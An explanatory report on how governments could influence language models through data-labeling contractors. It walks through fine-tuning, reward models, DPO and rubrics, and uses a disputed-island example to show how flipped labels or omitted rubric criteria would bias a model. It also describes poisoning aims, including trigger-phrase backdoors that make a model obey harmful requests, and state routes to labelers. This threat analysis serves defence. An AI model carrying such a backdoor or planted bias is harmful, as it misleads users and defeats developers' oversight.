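# Data-labeling contractors as a way for states to influence AI models

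## What labelers produce and how it shapes a language model

Data labeling is the paid work of writing, ranking, grading and checking the material from which AI models learn. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy much of it from data suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit labelers in many countries. The labelers' judgments shape how a model answers, what it refuses and which account of a disputed event it gives. A government that could direct some of those labelers might therefore change a model's behavior without breaking into the company that builds it. Researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data "poisoning" and the share of a dataset that an attacker has altered the "poison rate". Labelers' work enters training at several stages, and the effect of a given amount of poisoning depends on the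 stage.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese version of *You Could Be Next*, a feature that ran in The Verge and New York Magazine. It follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, on her first project for Mercor. Several hundred people were writing questions like those that users ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, and then a detailed list of what made an answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training.

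Suppose one of a labeler's questions is about which of two countries owns a disputed island. What she writes can reach the model in more than one way.

### Demonstrations

A developer first trains a language model on bulk text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Labelers contribute after that, in post-training, which covers all the later work the developer does to shape the model's behavior. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are example answers that a person has written or edited.

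The procedure is simple. The developer feeds in the question about the island and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that Katya's answer becomes more probable. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the goal as minimizing the average of

−log π(y | x)

over the dataset, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. The quantity is large wherever the model gave little probability to the labeler's next word. Training therefore presses hardest where the labeler departs from what the model would have written anyway. The labeler's own wording is the target, and if it is slanted, so is the target.

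*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of the whole procedure. Its recipe is now mostly of historical interest, but it still gives the clearest view of the labelers' part. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI and a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so by the measure of labeler preference, the contractors' work made more difference than a hundredfold gap in size.

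### Preference labels and the reward model

Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a labeler judged better. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers provides six pairwise comparisons for training, and a ranking of nine provides 36.

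The developer uses these pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers A to B to the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

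When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a probability of 0.73, and one whose reward is two points higher has a probability of 0.88. The reward model's weights are chosen to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, which is usually written as minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

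In the island example, answer A sets out both countries' claims, and answer B presents one government's position as settled fact. Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. An honest labeler marks A as better, while a labeler under instruction marks B. If the two scores could change independently, one training step of size 0.1 would change them as follows.

| Label | Probability of that label beforehand | Push on each score | A afterwards | B afterwards |
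|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better (honest) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| B is better (flipped) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The flipped label lowers the balanced answer's score and raises the slanted one's. It changes the scores about 2.7 times as much as the honest label would, because a less probable label produces a larger step. Its outsized effect does not last if many labelers judge the same pair, because the gap between the scores settles at the logarithm of the odds. The gap is about 2.2 with 90 honest labels in 100 and about 0.85 with 70, and the slanted answer scores higher only once more than half the labels favor it. In a real model, one set of weights produces all the scores, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar answers to similar questions.

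In the last stage the developer has the language model answer fresh prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the standard algorithm for it is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Ouyang and colleagues maximized, in essence,

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

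where π₀ is the model as it stood after fine-tuning and β sets the price of drifting away from it. Without the second term a model can settle on odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels at all. The labelers' judgments thus reached questions that no labeler had seen, through a scoring function that had generalized from them.

Two measurements from the same work are relevant to tampering. Honest labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so contradictory labels are common. Reward models trained on labels from four groups of labelers predicted a fifth group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the groups shared. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method aligns a model with "the stated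 preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their labelers and researchers.

### Direct preference optimization

A developer can also skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, and used the fact that its best solution has a known form. The ideal model gives each answer its old probability, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

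r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would be very expensive. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains depends on the language model's own probabilities, so the developer can train the model on the preference pairs directly. This is DPO. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters it did as well as PPO-based training or better.

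Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model's current ordering of the two contradicts the label. At the start, the model is identical to its reference copy, so the implied rewards are all zero and a flipped label changes the model as much as an honest one would, in the opposite direction. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO's use of preference data as more direct than RLHF's. A flipped label on the island question therefore acts on the model that users will talk to, and the developer has no separate reward model to inspect.

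### Rubrics and training environments

Chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much practical work, according to 凤凰网. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model improve by trial and error. Legal briefs and financial analyses have no such test, so developers began paying professionals to write tests for them.

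The result is the rubric, the list that Katya drew up after her ideal answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a typical way of turning it into a reward. Each criterion has a weight w, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ w·c / Σ w

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the island question might have one of each: state both claims, date the relevant treaty, mention the population, and avoid presenting ownership as settled. An answer that fails only the last criterion scores 2.0 out of a possible 2.9, or 0.69. If the rubric's writer leaves that criterion out, the same slanted answer gets the full reward every time the model gives it.

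A reinforcement-learning environment extends the idea from a model's answers to its actions. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, define it as the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a file system or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it consists of a prompt and a grader. The model might have to fix a bug, which the grader checks by running the software's tests, or build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, now sell environments too. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

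Long chains of labelers make these products. Some write rubrics, and others grade those rubrics. Some write out the steps that led to an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others write "stumpers", requests on which current models fail. For what Mercor calls world-building, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants receive email accounts and calendars and role-play an office. They produce a hundred or more files about, for example, a fictional mining company that is considering a move into data centers. A second team then uses the files to devise tasks that a model fails, and writes the rubrics for them. In mathematics the work can be narrower. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a labeler who gave a model problems and, when its reasoning failed, marked the first wrong line.

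### The mix of human and automatic feedback

In 2022 people wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers, report that a software test or a language model applying a rubric now typically does the scoring during reinforcement learning. One person's task can produce many scores, because the model may attempt it 64 or 128 times and the automated grader scores every attempt. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in that many attempts, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails.

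Research has also moved toward rubrics. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes them as the way to extend the success of automatically checked rewards in code and mathematics to open-ended tasks, and mentions a method in which the model being trained grades itself. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

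AI can also write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts. It scored 34.8 percent with human-written rubrics and about the same, 35.9 percent, with AI-written rubrics based on reference answers. When the AI wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0 percent. The model is small by current standards, and the study comes from Scale AI, a data supplier. Still, it suggests that a developer can more easily do without human rubric writers than without trustworthy reference answers.

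None of this has reduced spending on people. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, and that about 91 percent of it came from makers of AI models. People also still grade model output directly. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors who grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs against rubrics, and in her second project Katya judged real conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

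Barber and Denain give no percentage for the split between human and automatic feedback, and the suppliers they spoke to often do not know what a developer does with a finished task. The human share also depends on how it is measured. People probably produce a tiny share of the scores that a model receives in training, but they contribute much more to the standards behind those scores, since they still write many of the tasks, reference answers and rubrics. AI tools produce some of this supposedly human work. One labeler told her interviewer that she had used Copilot and ChatGPT for her stumpers, against the rules, after Mercor cut the time for a task from eight hours to three and a half.

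### The attacker and three possible aims

The attacker can influence only what labelers submit. They have no access to the developer's code or the model's weights, and they cannot choose the training method. Sanderson and colleagues study a similar attacker, who can replace a limited share of the examples at one or more stages of post-training while the developer follows a fixed procedure.

The attacker in these experiments can add text to prompts and draw on the whole dataset, which a labeler may not be able to do. A labeler who ranks answers supplied by someone else can only misreport which is better, and sees only the items in her own queue. She may not know which company's model she is affecting, or even who employs her. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* notes that Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. Newer kinds of work give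 labelers more control, since someone who writes the question, the ideal answer and the rubric determines nearly everything in that training example.

What such an attacker might want falls under three headings, and they make very different demands on the data.

A general shift changes the model's behavior across all subjects, for instance by making it more likely to state falsehoods or help with harmful requests. To cause one, colluding labelers, who follow a shared hidden instruction, would have to counteract honest work on every kind of task. They would also change qualities that developers routinely measure. OpenAI, for example, tested InstructGPT for truthfulness and toxicity in 2022.

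A bias confined to one subject changes the model's answer about the island but not its answers about tax law or cooking. Only honest labels on or near that subject counteract the colluding labelers' labels. If 300 of 30,000 comparisons concerned the island, 151 flipped labels would be a majority on the subject and about half a percent of the dataset. This is the obvious aim for a government with a particular grievance or claim, and general quality tests could easily miss the bias.

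A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues used a short fixed phrase as the trigger and measured success by how often the finished model obeyed harmful requests that contained it. Honest labelers have little reason to use the same phrase, so few of their examples teach the model not to respond to it. The difficulty is getting the trigger into the data. Labelers who write prompts can insert it themselves, but those who only rank answers have to wait for it to appear in a prompt.

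## Who employs the labelers and where they work

The leading AI developers buy from many of the same suppliers, so one supplier's labelers may work on several rival models. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study that Scale AI commissioned, lists seven main customers for generative-AI data: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI. It estimates the industry's 2024 worldwide revenue at $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion. The low figure is the sum of what companies in the industry have disclosed, and the high figure is the average of market-research firms' estimates. Both include labeling for self-driving cars, medical scans and other uses that have little to do with chatbots.

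### The main suppliers

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now sells training data and evaluations. Weinberg and Hornstein report that it has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. According to financial documents the two reporters saw, makers of AI models accounted for about $560 million, or 91 percent, of Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026. Gross revenue is what customers paid before Mercor paid its contractors.

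茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, gives more details from the documents. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and contractors receive about two-thirds of what customers pay. The summary describes the 70 percent rise in revenue as growth over the same months of 2025, but Weinberg and Hornstein compared the half-year with all of 2025, which would put that year's revenue near $360 million.

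Mercor expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks and other companies buy evaluations for their own systems. For now it depends on a few customers, who can leave quickly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack on Mercor's software supply chain in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also attributes the loss of Meta to the breach.

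Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 and still runs it. Surge built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math problems that OpenAI used to train and measure mathematical reasoning. *Surge AI*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualized revenue in 2024 at $1.2 billion and attributes the growth mainly to about a dozen AI developers, most notably OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. On that estimate, Surge took 8 to 15 percent of the industry's worldwide revenue. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025. That figure needs more caution because Surge is private and outsiders cannot check its accounts.

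Scale AI, for years the best-known name in the industry, is now moving toward other work. In 2025 Meta put $14.3 billion into the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI effort. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reports that Scale's business in applications for companies is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December 2026 Scale cut jobs from the team that serves AI developers, including OpenAI and Google. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, quotes a company spokesman as saying that Scale was still investing in that business. The cuts affected Scale's own employees, a much smaller group than the freelance labelers.

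Scale's freelancers know the company mainly by the names of its two platforms, Outlier and Remotasks. On Outlier, people with professional or academic knowledge open an account and choose their own hours. Scale matches them to tasks its customers have requested, collects the results and sells them as a product. Remotasks has recruited in poorer countries, including Kenya and Venezuela.

Turing and Handshake, like Mercor, started in recruiting before they moved into data labeling. Turing placed remote software engineers, and Handshake draws its experts from an academic network. Neither appears to publish a count of active labelers. Older outsourcing and translation companies such as Appen, Telus International and TransPerfect also hire labelers. So does iMerit, which the services company EXL has bought.

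Some developers use their own employees to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes engineers who were openly angry that Meta had drafted them to do this work. The whole unit, not just its labelers, has 6,500 people. China has its own labeling suppliers, one of which reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2026 on only $30 million of orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

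### Registered accounts and active workers

Published headcounts for the same company can differ more than a hundredfold, because some include everyone who has signed up and others only people who are working. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, gave the largest figure for the company in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced its latest funding round. The smallest is in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times feature, and Sacra gives several in between. For Surge, the directory AI Engineer repeats Chen's 2025 estimate.

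| Workforce | Number | What it counts | Source and kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over 5 million | experts in its "network" | Foody, company claim |
| Mercor | over 300,000 | people in its talent pool | Sacra, investment research |
| Mercor | over 100,000 | contractors it has ever hired | Sacra, investment research |
| Mercor | 30,000 | contractors it currently pays | The Star, press report |
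| Surge AI | over 1 million | contractors it works with | AI Engineer, chief executive's estimate |
| Surge AI | about 50,000 | expert contractors | Sacra, investment research |
| United States, all suppliers | about 200,000 | people with any earnings from labeling in 2024 | Oxford Economics, model commissioned by Scale |

Mercor doesn't pay out enough for the five million to be working regularly, although Foody wrote that they were "getting paid to train frontier AI models". The company says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, which would be about 80 cents a day each for five million people. For 30,000 people, it would be about $930 a week each, or roughly ten hours of work at $90 an hour.

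The figure of $4 million a day fits the financial documents, since two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day and revenue was still rising when the feature appeared in August. The 30,000 figure has weaker support. The Star gives it as the number of people paid in a single day, while Sacra gives 30,000 or more as the number active in a week. The weekly reading is more cautious, since fewer people work on any one day than over a whole week. Mercor was already giving the number 30,000 in October 2025, before most of its recent growth, so the true figure for late 2026 may well be higher.

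The same kind of check casts doubt on Chen's figure of one million contractors at Surge. With that many, revenue of $1.2 billion would average $1,200 per contractor for the year, before Surge took its share. With 50,000 contractors, the average would be $24,000, which is more plausible for expert work. Chen's figure may include people who did a few tasks and left.

The figure of 200,000 Americans is also an estimate. Oxford Economics combined Scale's own data with an estimate of the size of the US market, then adjusted for people who work on more than one platform. It estimates that the industry itself added $2.1 billion to the US economy in 2024, a figure that covers pay, profits and taxes. Even if all of that had gone to the labelers, they would have received an average of about $10,500 each, so the average labeler worked part-time or for only part of the year. The study calls their work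 "earning opportunities" and counts it separately from the industry's 9,000 full-time jobs.

None of the figures in the table is an official statistic, and no government appears to publish a count of the people who label data for language models. Adding up the suppliers' own numbers would count many labelers more than once, because they hold accounts with several companies.

### From cheap labels to paid experts

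In the early 2020s, Kenyan employees of Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, earned less than $2 an hour for classifying disturbing material used to train ChatGPT's systems. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as typical of how the industry grew. By October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is more than 200 times what Sama's workers earned, but it is an advertised rate for one profession, and probably few labelers earn it.

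One reason for paying such rates is the demand for rubrics written by professionals. Another, according to Oxford Economics, is that developers have already collected much of the publicly available text, so further progress depends more on new material and on better labels for existing material.

This demand brought in highly educated workers. In the study's October 2025 survey of 914 American labelers on Outlier, 84 percent held at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. More than 40 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with 17 percent of the workforce. Nearly all had other commitments, such as a job, a degree course or a family to look after. Scale helped prepare the questions and the respondents volunteered, so the results may favor the company, but there is little obvious reason to doubt the figures on degrees.

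Some labelers also come from Britain and the rest of Europe. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who was about to begin a PhD in literature in December 2024 when he noticed an online advertisement for Outlier.

The turn to experts therefore directed more of the money toward rich countries and people whose credentials a supplier can easily verify. A degree alone has not been enough to get expert work. The members of the African Content Moderators Union in the study by Pidoux and colleagues all had university degrees, in subjects such as psychology and international relations, and had worked for Sama or its competitor Majorel on the terms the union now contests. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025), a study of labelers in Latin America, similarly reports that platforms reserve the better-paid tasks, such as writing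 out chains of reasoning, for people with particular credentials or corporate affiliations. Most of the women it describes do not get these tasks.

The same change is under way within India. Labeling has become a source of jobs in smaller cities, according to Ananthu C U (2026), in *iMerit’s Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India’s data annotation jobs*. The interview describes a future in which Indian workers move from routine labeling to evaluating models and probing them for dangerous behavior. Basu's company sells those services, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast.

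Cheap labeling still exists, but pay offers and the kind of people suppliers recruit show a shift toward well-paid professionals. Nobody has published spending by country before and after this shift. A government that wants influence over labelers would find that these professionals, many of them in the United States, now do more of the work that most affects a model, such as writing rubrics.

### Labelers by country

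The United States is the only country in the table with a national estimate, and even there suppliers' descriptions conflict. Surge's profile on the job site Wellfound describes "an elite workforce based in the US" and contrasts it with call centers overseas. That is hard to reconcile with a million contractors or with Surge offering work in more than 70 languages. The description may have been accurate when the company was smaller.

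Evidence that Scale has labelers in Europe comes from five complaints that the privacy organization noyb has brought against it in four countries under the European Union's data-protection law. Noyb alleges that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while Outlier's freelancers were training models. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, notes that Scale has no base in the EU. Its European labelers therefore work for a company with no establishment in their own regulators' jurisdiction. People elsewhere may be using some accounts that appear to belong to Europeans, since AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in such accounts.

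Pidoux and colleagues worked with the moderators' union to map data-labeling companies in Africa, combining desk research with what union members knew about companies that had employed them. They found 17 large firms operating in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mainly for North American and European clients. The map also includes firms that moderate social-media posts, work that overlaps with labeling because moderators' decisions become training data for automatic filters. It shows where companies operate but not how large their operations are, so a country with one small office counts as much as Kenya.

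A map of companies also leaves out people who work alone. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that companies, call centers and start-ups recruit some data workers, but most find tasks on international platforms such as Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and Clickworker. These platform workers are formally independent providers, and no local firm employs them.

Mushro reports that the largest groups of labelers in Latin America come from Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Peru, and links the pattern to economic and political crises that left people without reliable work at home. She describes a mother of two in Caracas who logs in to Remotasks at four in the morning. If she is 15 minutes late, other workers may already have taken every task. Half of Mushro's 30 survey respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Mushro, who is affiliated with the data supplier Sapien, found the respondents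 through online communities and personal contacts. Her survey is useful for its detail about labelers' working lives, but not for estimating how many there are.

Mushro also believes that the world's labelers are concentrated in Venezuela, Colombia, Nigeria, Vietnam, India and the Philippines. Her informal estimate relies partly on where Sapien's own workers are, and a supplier with other customers might produce a different list. It leaves out Kenya, which other researchers consider a center of the industry. None of these countries has a public headcount as firm as the American one, which is itself modelled.

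*Where does AI come from?* (2025), which traced supply chains across Europe, Africa and Latin America, found that different kinds of data work are organized differently and done in different places. A single ranking of countries would therefore be misleading. For example, a country could lead the world in drawing boxes around cars in video but contribute almost nothing to a chatbot's answers on politics.

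### Subcontracting and what labelers know about their customer

Labelers work under two main arrangements. On a platform such as Outlier, a labeler is an independent contractor who accepts tasks through a website, and software does most of the managing. An outsourcing company such as Sama hires employees, often on short contracts, and has human supervisors manage them. Pidoux and colleagues write that the outsourcing model suits work whose rules change often, because a manager can redirect a team quickly.

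American lawyers dispute whether labelers are really independent contractors. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) reports that the Clarkson Law Firm alleges Surge demanded unpaid training, which would contradict the definition of a contractor, and that the firm made similar allegations against Scale in 2024. The classification also affects supervision, because a company has less day-to-day contact with independent contractors than with employees and may know little about their other work.

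The two arrangements can be part of one chain. A developer orders data from a supplier, the supplier passes some of the work to an outsourcing company or a platform with a different name, and that company finds the labelers. The customer at the top can change any of the arrangements below it. Two members of the moderators' union worked on Facebook posts for Sama, and both lost their jobs when the project moved to Majorel.

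Each company in the supply chain can pass on less information than it received, and labelers such as Katya and the Kenyan workers on Remotasks end up knowing little about whom they serve. Confidentiality clauses stop workers from sharing what they know with each other, and according to Pidoux and colleagues, industry secrecy has kept the supply chain opaque even to researchers. Developers have a commercial reason for the secrecy, because competitors can infer from a large order for, say, tax questions which skill a future model is meant to have.

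Labelers who don't know the customer will find it harder to target one particular company's model, but they may still be able to narrow down the possibilities. Given where Mercor's revenue came from, someone on one of its projects in early 2026 could assume that the buyer was probably an AI developer, and there are few large ones. It can be just as hard for a developer to know who is working on its project. If it buys finished rubrics through two intermediaries, it has only their word for who wrote them and where.

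### Staffing by language and specialty

A state with a particular claim to defend would care more about how many people label material in its language or on its history than about the total number of labelers. Public evidence on this is thin, but a rough calculation suggests that some of these groups are small. If, for example, four-fifths of Surge's 50,000 expert contractors worked in English, the other 10,000 would cover about 70 languages, an average of about 140 people per language. Large languages such as Spanish would have far more, leaving many others with a few dozen.

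The workforce is similarly divided by specialty. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. If Mercor's 30,000 active contractors covered all of them, they would average fewer than 40 per occupation. Their actual distribution is very uneven, since Sacra reports that a single Mercor project can employ more than 5,000 contractors. If one project employs a sixth of the active workforce, the rarest specialties must have very few people.

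A model's Spanish could depend disproportionately on people in Spain, even though Latin America has most of the world's Spanish speakers and many labelers in need of work. Mushro writes that customers strongly prefer the Spanish of Spain to any Latin American variety, and that recordings from the Iberian Peninsula can earn more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Her comparison concerns audio, and the preference may be weaker for written answers.

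Outsourcing companies choose locations for low wages and for historical ties with the customer's country, as Pidoux and colleagues illustrate with France and Madagascar. Work in French can therefore take place under a government other than France's. Pidoux and colleagues also point out that technology companies have assigned few or no moderators to many African languages, although outsourcing firms in Africa moderate content for English-speaking markets. If developers staff labeling in the same way, a model's behavior in one of those African languages may depend on a few people.

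English was the main language of 84 percent of the American labelers in the Oxford Economics survey, but respondents spoke nearly 30 languages at home, and about a third knew additional languages such as Spanish, Russian or Chinese. A supplier that needs answers in Russian or Chinese can therefore find some of the writers in the United States. Labelers who emigrated from Russia or China are outside the reach of the police there, though they may have relatives still living in those countries.

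The large suppliers do not appear to publish how many labelers they have by language, by country within a language, or by subject. It is also not public how often developers order work on contested political questions as a separate project, which would give it to a small team, and how often such questions come up in general tasks that thousands of people share. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a question about the disputed island would go to ten labelers or a thousand, or how many of them live in either country that claims it.

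## How a state could reach the labelers

A government can find out more than most outsiders about who labels data on its territory, because labelers receive payments from abroad, pay taxes and use local internet providers. It could try to bribe or threaten these labelers. It could also gain control of their employer, send in its own workers under false names, break into a supplier's computers, or influence the guidelines that honest labelers follow. These routes differ in how much of the data the state could change and how many people would have to keep the secret.

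| Route | What the state could change | Who would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a supplier or its local subsidiary | whole batches, the guidelines, and who gets which task | a few managers |
| Payment or pressure on labelers | the labels of the people it recruits | every recruit, and whoever recruits them |
| State workers under false identities | the labels from the accounts they run | the workers and their superiors |
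| Intrusion into a supplier's systems | whole batches, after labelers have finished them | the intruders |
| Influence over guidelines or reviewers | the instructions, or which work passes review | one person or a few |

### The public record

Web and news searches in December 2026, which were not exhaustive, found no publicly documented case of a state directing labelers to alter a foreign AI model. In *Poison the Well*, a 2023 paper for Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, Falk and Brown warned that this could happen but wrote that there was no evidence of it so far.

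Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that adversaries "increasingly" exploit crowdsourced labeling platforms, but the passage cites academic research and describes no incident. None of the memorandum's four main case studies involves paid labelers. In one, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Two others come from research on web-scale datasets and on a model for dosing the drug warfarin. Only the fourth involves a state-linked campaign, the Russian "Pravda" network of more than 180 sham news sites. Over 1,900 links to those sites appeared in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, from which AI developers collect text. The network did not need labelers because it could publish its material openly.

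MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on compromised data that mentions attackers changing the labels a hired labeling service produces. The entry, reproduced on the *Data* page of the website insidejob, marks the technique as seen in real attacks. Because the entry covers every kind of data source, including open datasets, the mark doesn't establish that this has happened at a labeling service.

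The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Honest labelers disagree so often that a few slanted labels would look ordinary, and a supplier that discovered them would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Similarly, Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* reports that few firms will discuss having hired North Korean workers by mistake, because they fear embarrassment and legal trouble. The North Korean scheme became public anyway, partly because salaries and shipped laptops leave prosecutors much more evidence than a slanted label does.

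### Control of a supplier

Whoever controls a supplier knows which developer ordered the work, which most labelers do not, and can send every question about a disputed island to a chosen team. The labelers could still honestly follow the guidelines they receive.

Suppliers often work alongside developers during training and can learn which capabilities a developer is trying to improve, according to Hovde (2025) in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hovde warns that a foreign competitor could use a supplier to steal that knowledge or, in the worst case, to sabotage American models, but gives no example of a supplier that deliberately delivered corrupted data.

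A state can have power over a supplier it does not own by giving orders to the supplier's office or subsidiary on its territory. Hovde names Sapien, a company headquartered in San Francisco that employs labelers around the world, particularly in China. The Chinese government often helps labeling companies with low-interest loans and cheap office space. According to *Global data empires* (2025), an academic comparison of China and the United States, Chinese AI companies either label data in-house or send it to labeling bases in smaller cities. Local governments and private companies often manage these bases together.

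Officials at such a base would hardly need to infiltrate it, but its work goes mainly into Chinese models. Hovde likewise describes American suppliers' operations in China as aimed at the Chinese market. Controlling these offices would give Beijing a way to influence a foreign model only if the offices also worked on foreign orders.

Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that American officials should stop this trade. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American labeling firms. Scale AI does not take part in the trade, according to *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a post on the company's own site. A large customer can threaten to leave, but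 it has no authority over what the supplier delivers to others. By the estimate Hovde uses, each leading AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on labeled data, so a supplier that corrupted one American customer's data to please Chinese customers would risk the larger part of its business.

The closest precedent for this route is Toloka, a crowd-work platform that belonged to the Russian internet company Yandex until the group split up in 2024. Companies in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Russia ran it under Yandex's Dutch parent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that two Russian firms, NTechLab and Tevian, had used Toloka to train facial-recognition software. The firms' tasks were done by workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Some tasks involved drawing boxes around human bodies, and one offered 50 cents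 for five photographs of the worker's own face. Both firms supplied Moscow's surveillance system, which the authorities used to find and detain protesters.

The European Union imposed sanctions on both firms in July 2023, and the Bureau found signs that their tasks continued on Toloka afterwards. Toloka replied that the firms had contracted only with its Russian subsidiary, and that none of its European or American companies had served them or taken their money.

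This case shows that labelers abroad can serve a state's purposes without realizing it. Toloka's workers could often see which company had requested a task, but a name like Tevian would have meant little to most of them. Telling labelers who the customer is may therefore protect against misuse less than it seems to. The case is not an example of a state corrupting someone else's system, since the foreign labelers improved a Russian one. The Bureau also does not report that the Russian government gave Toloka any instructions on labeling.

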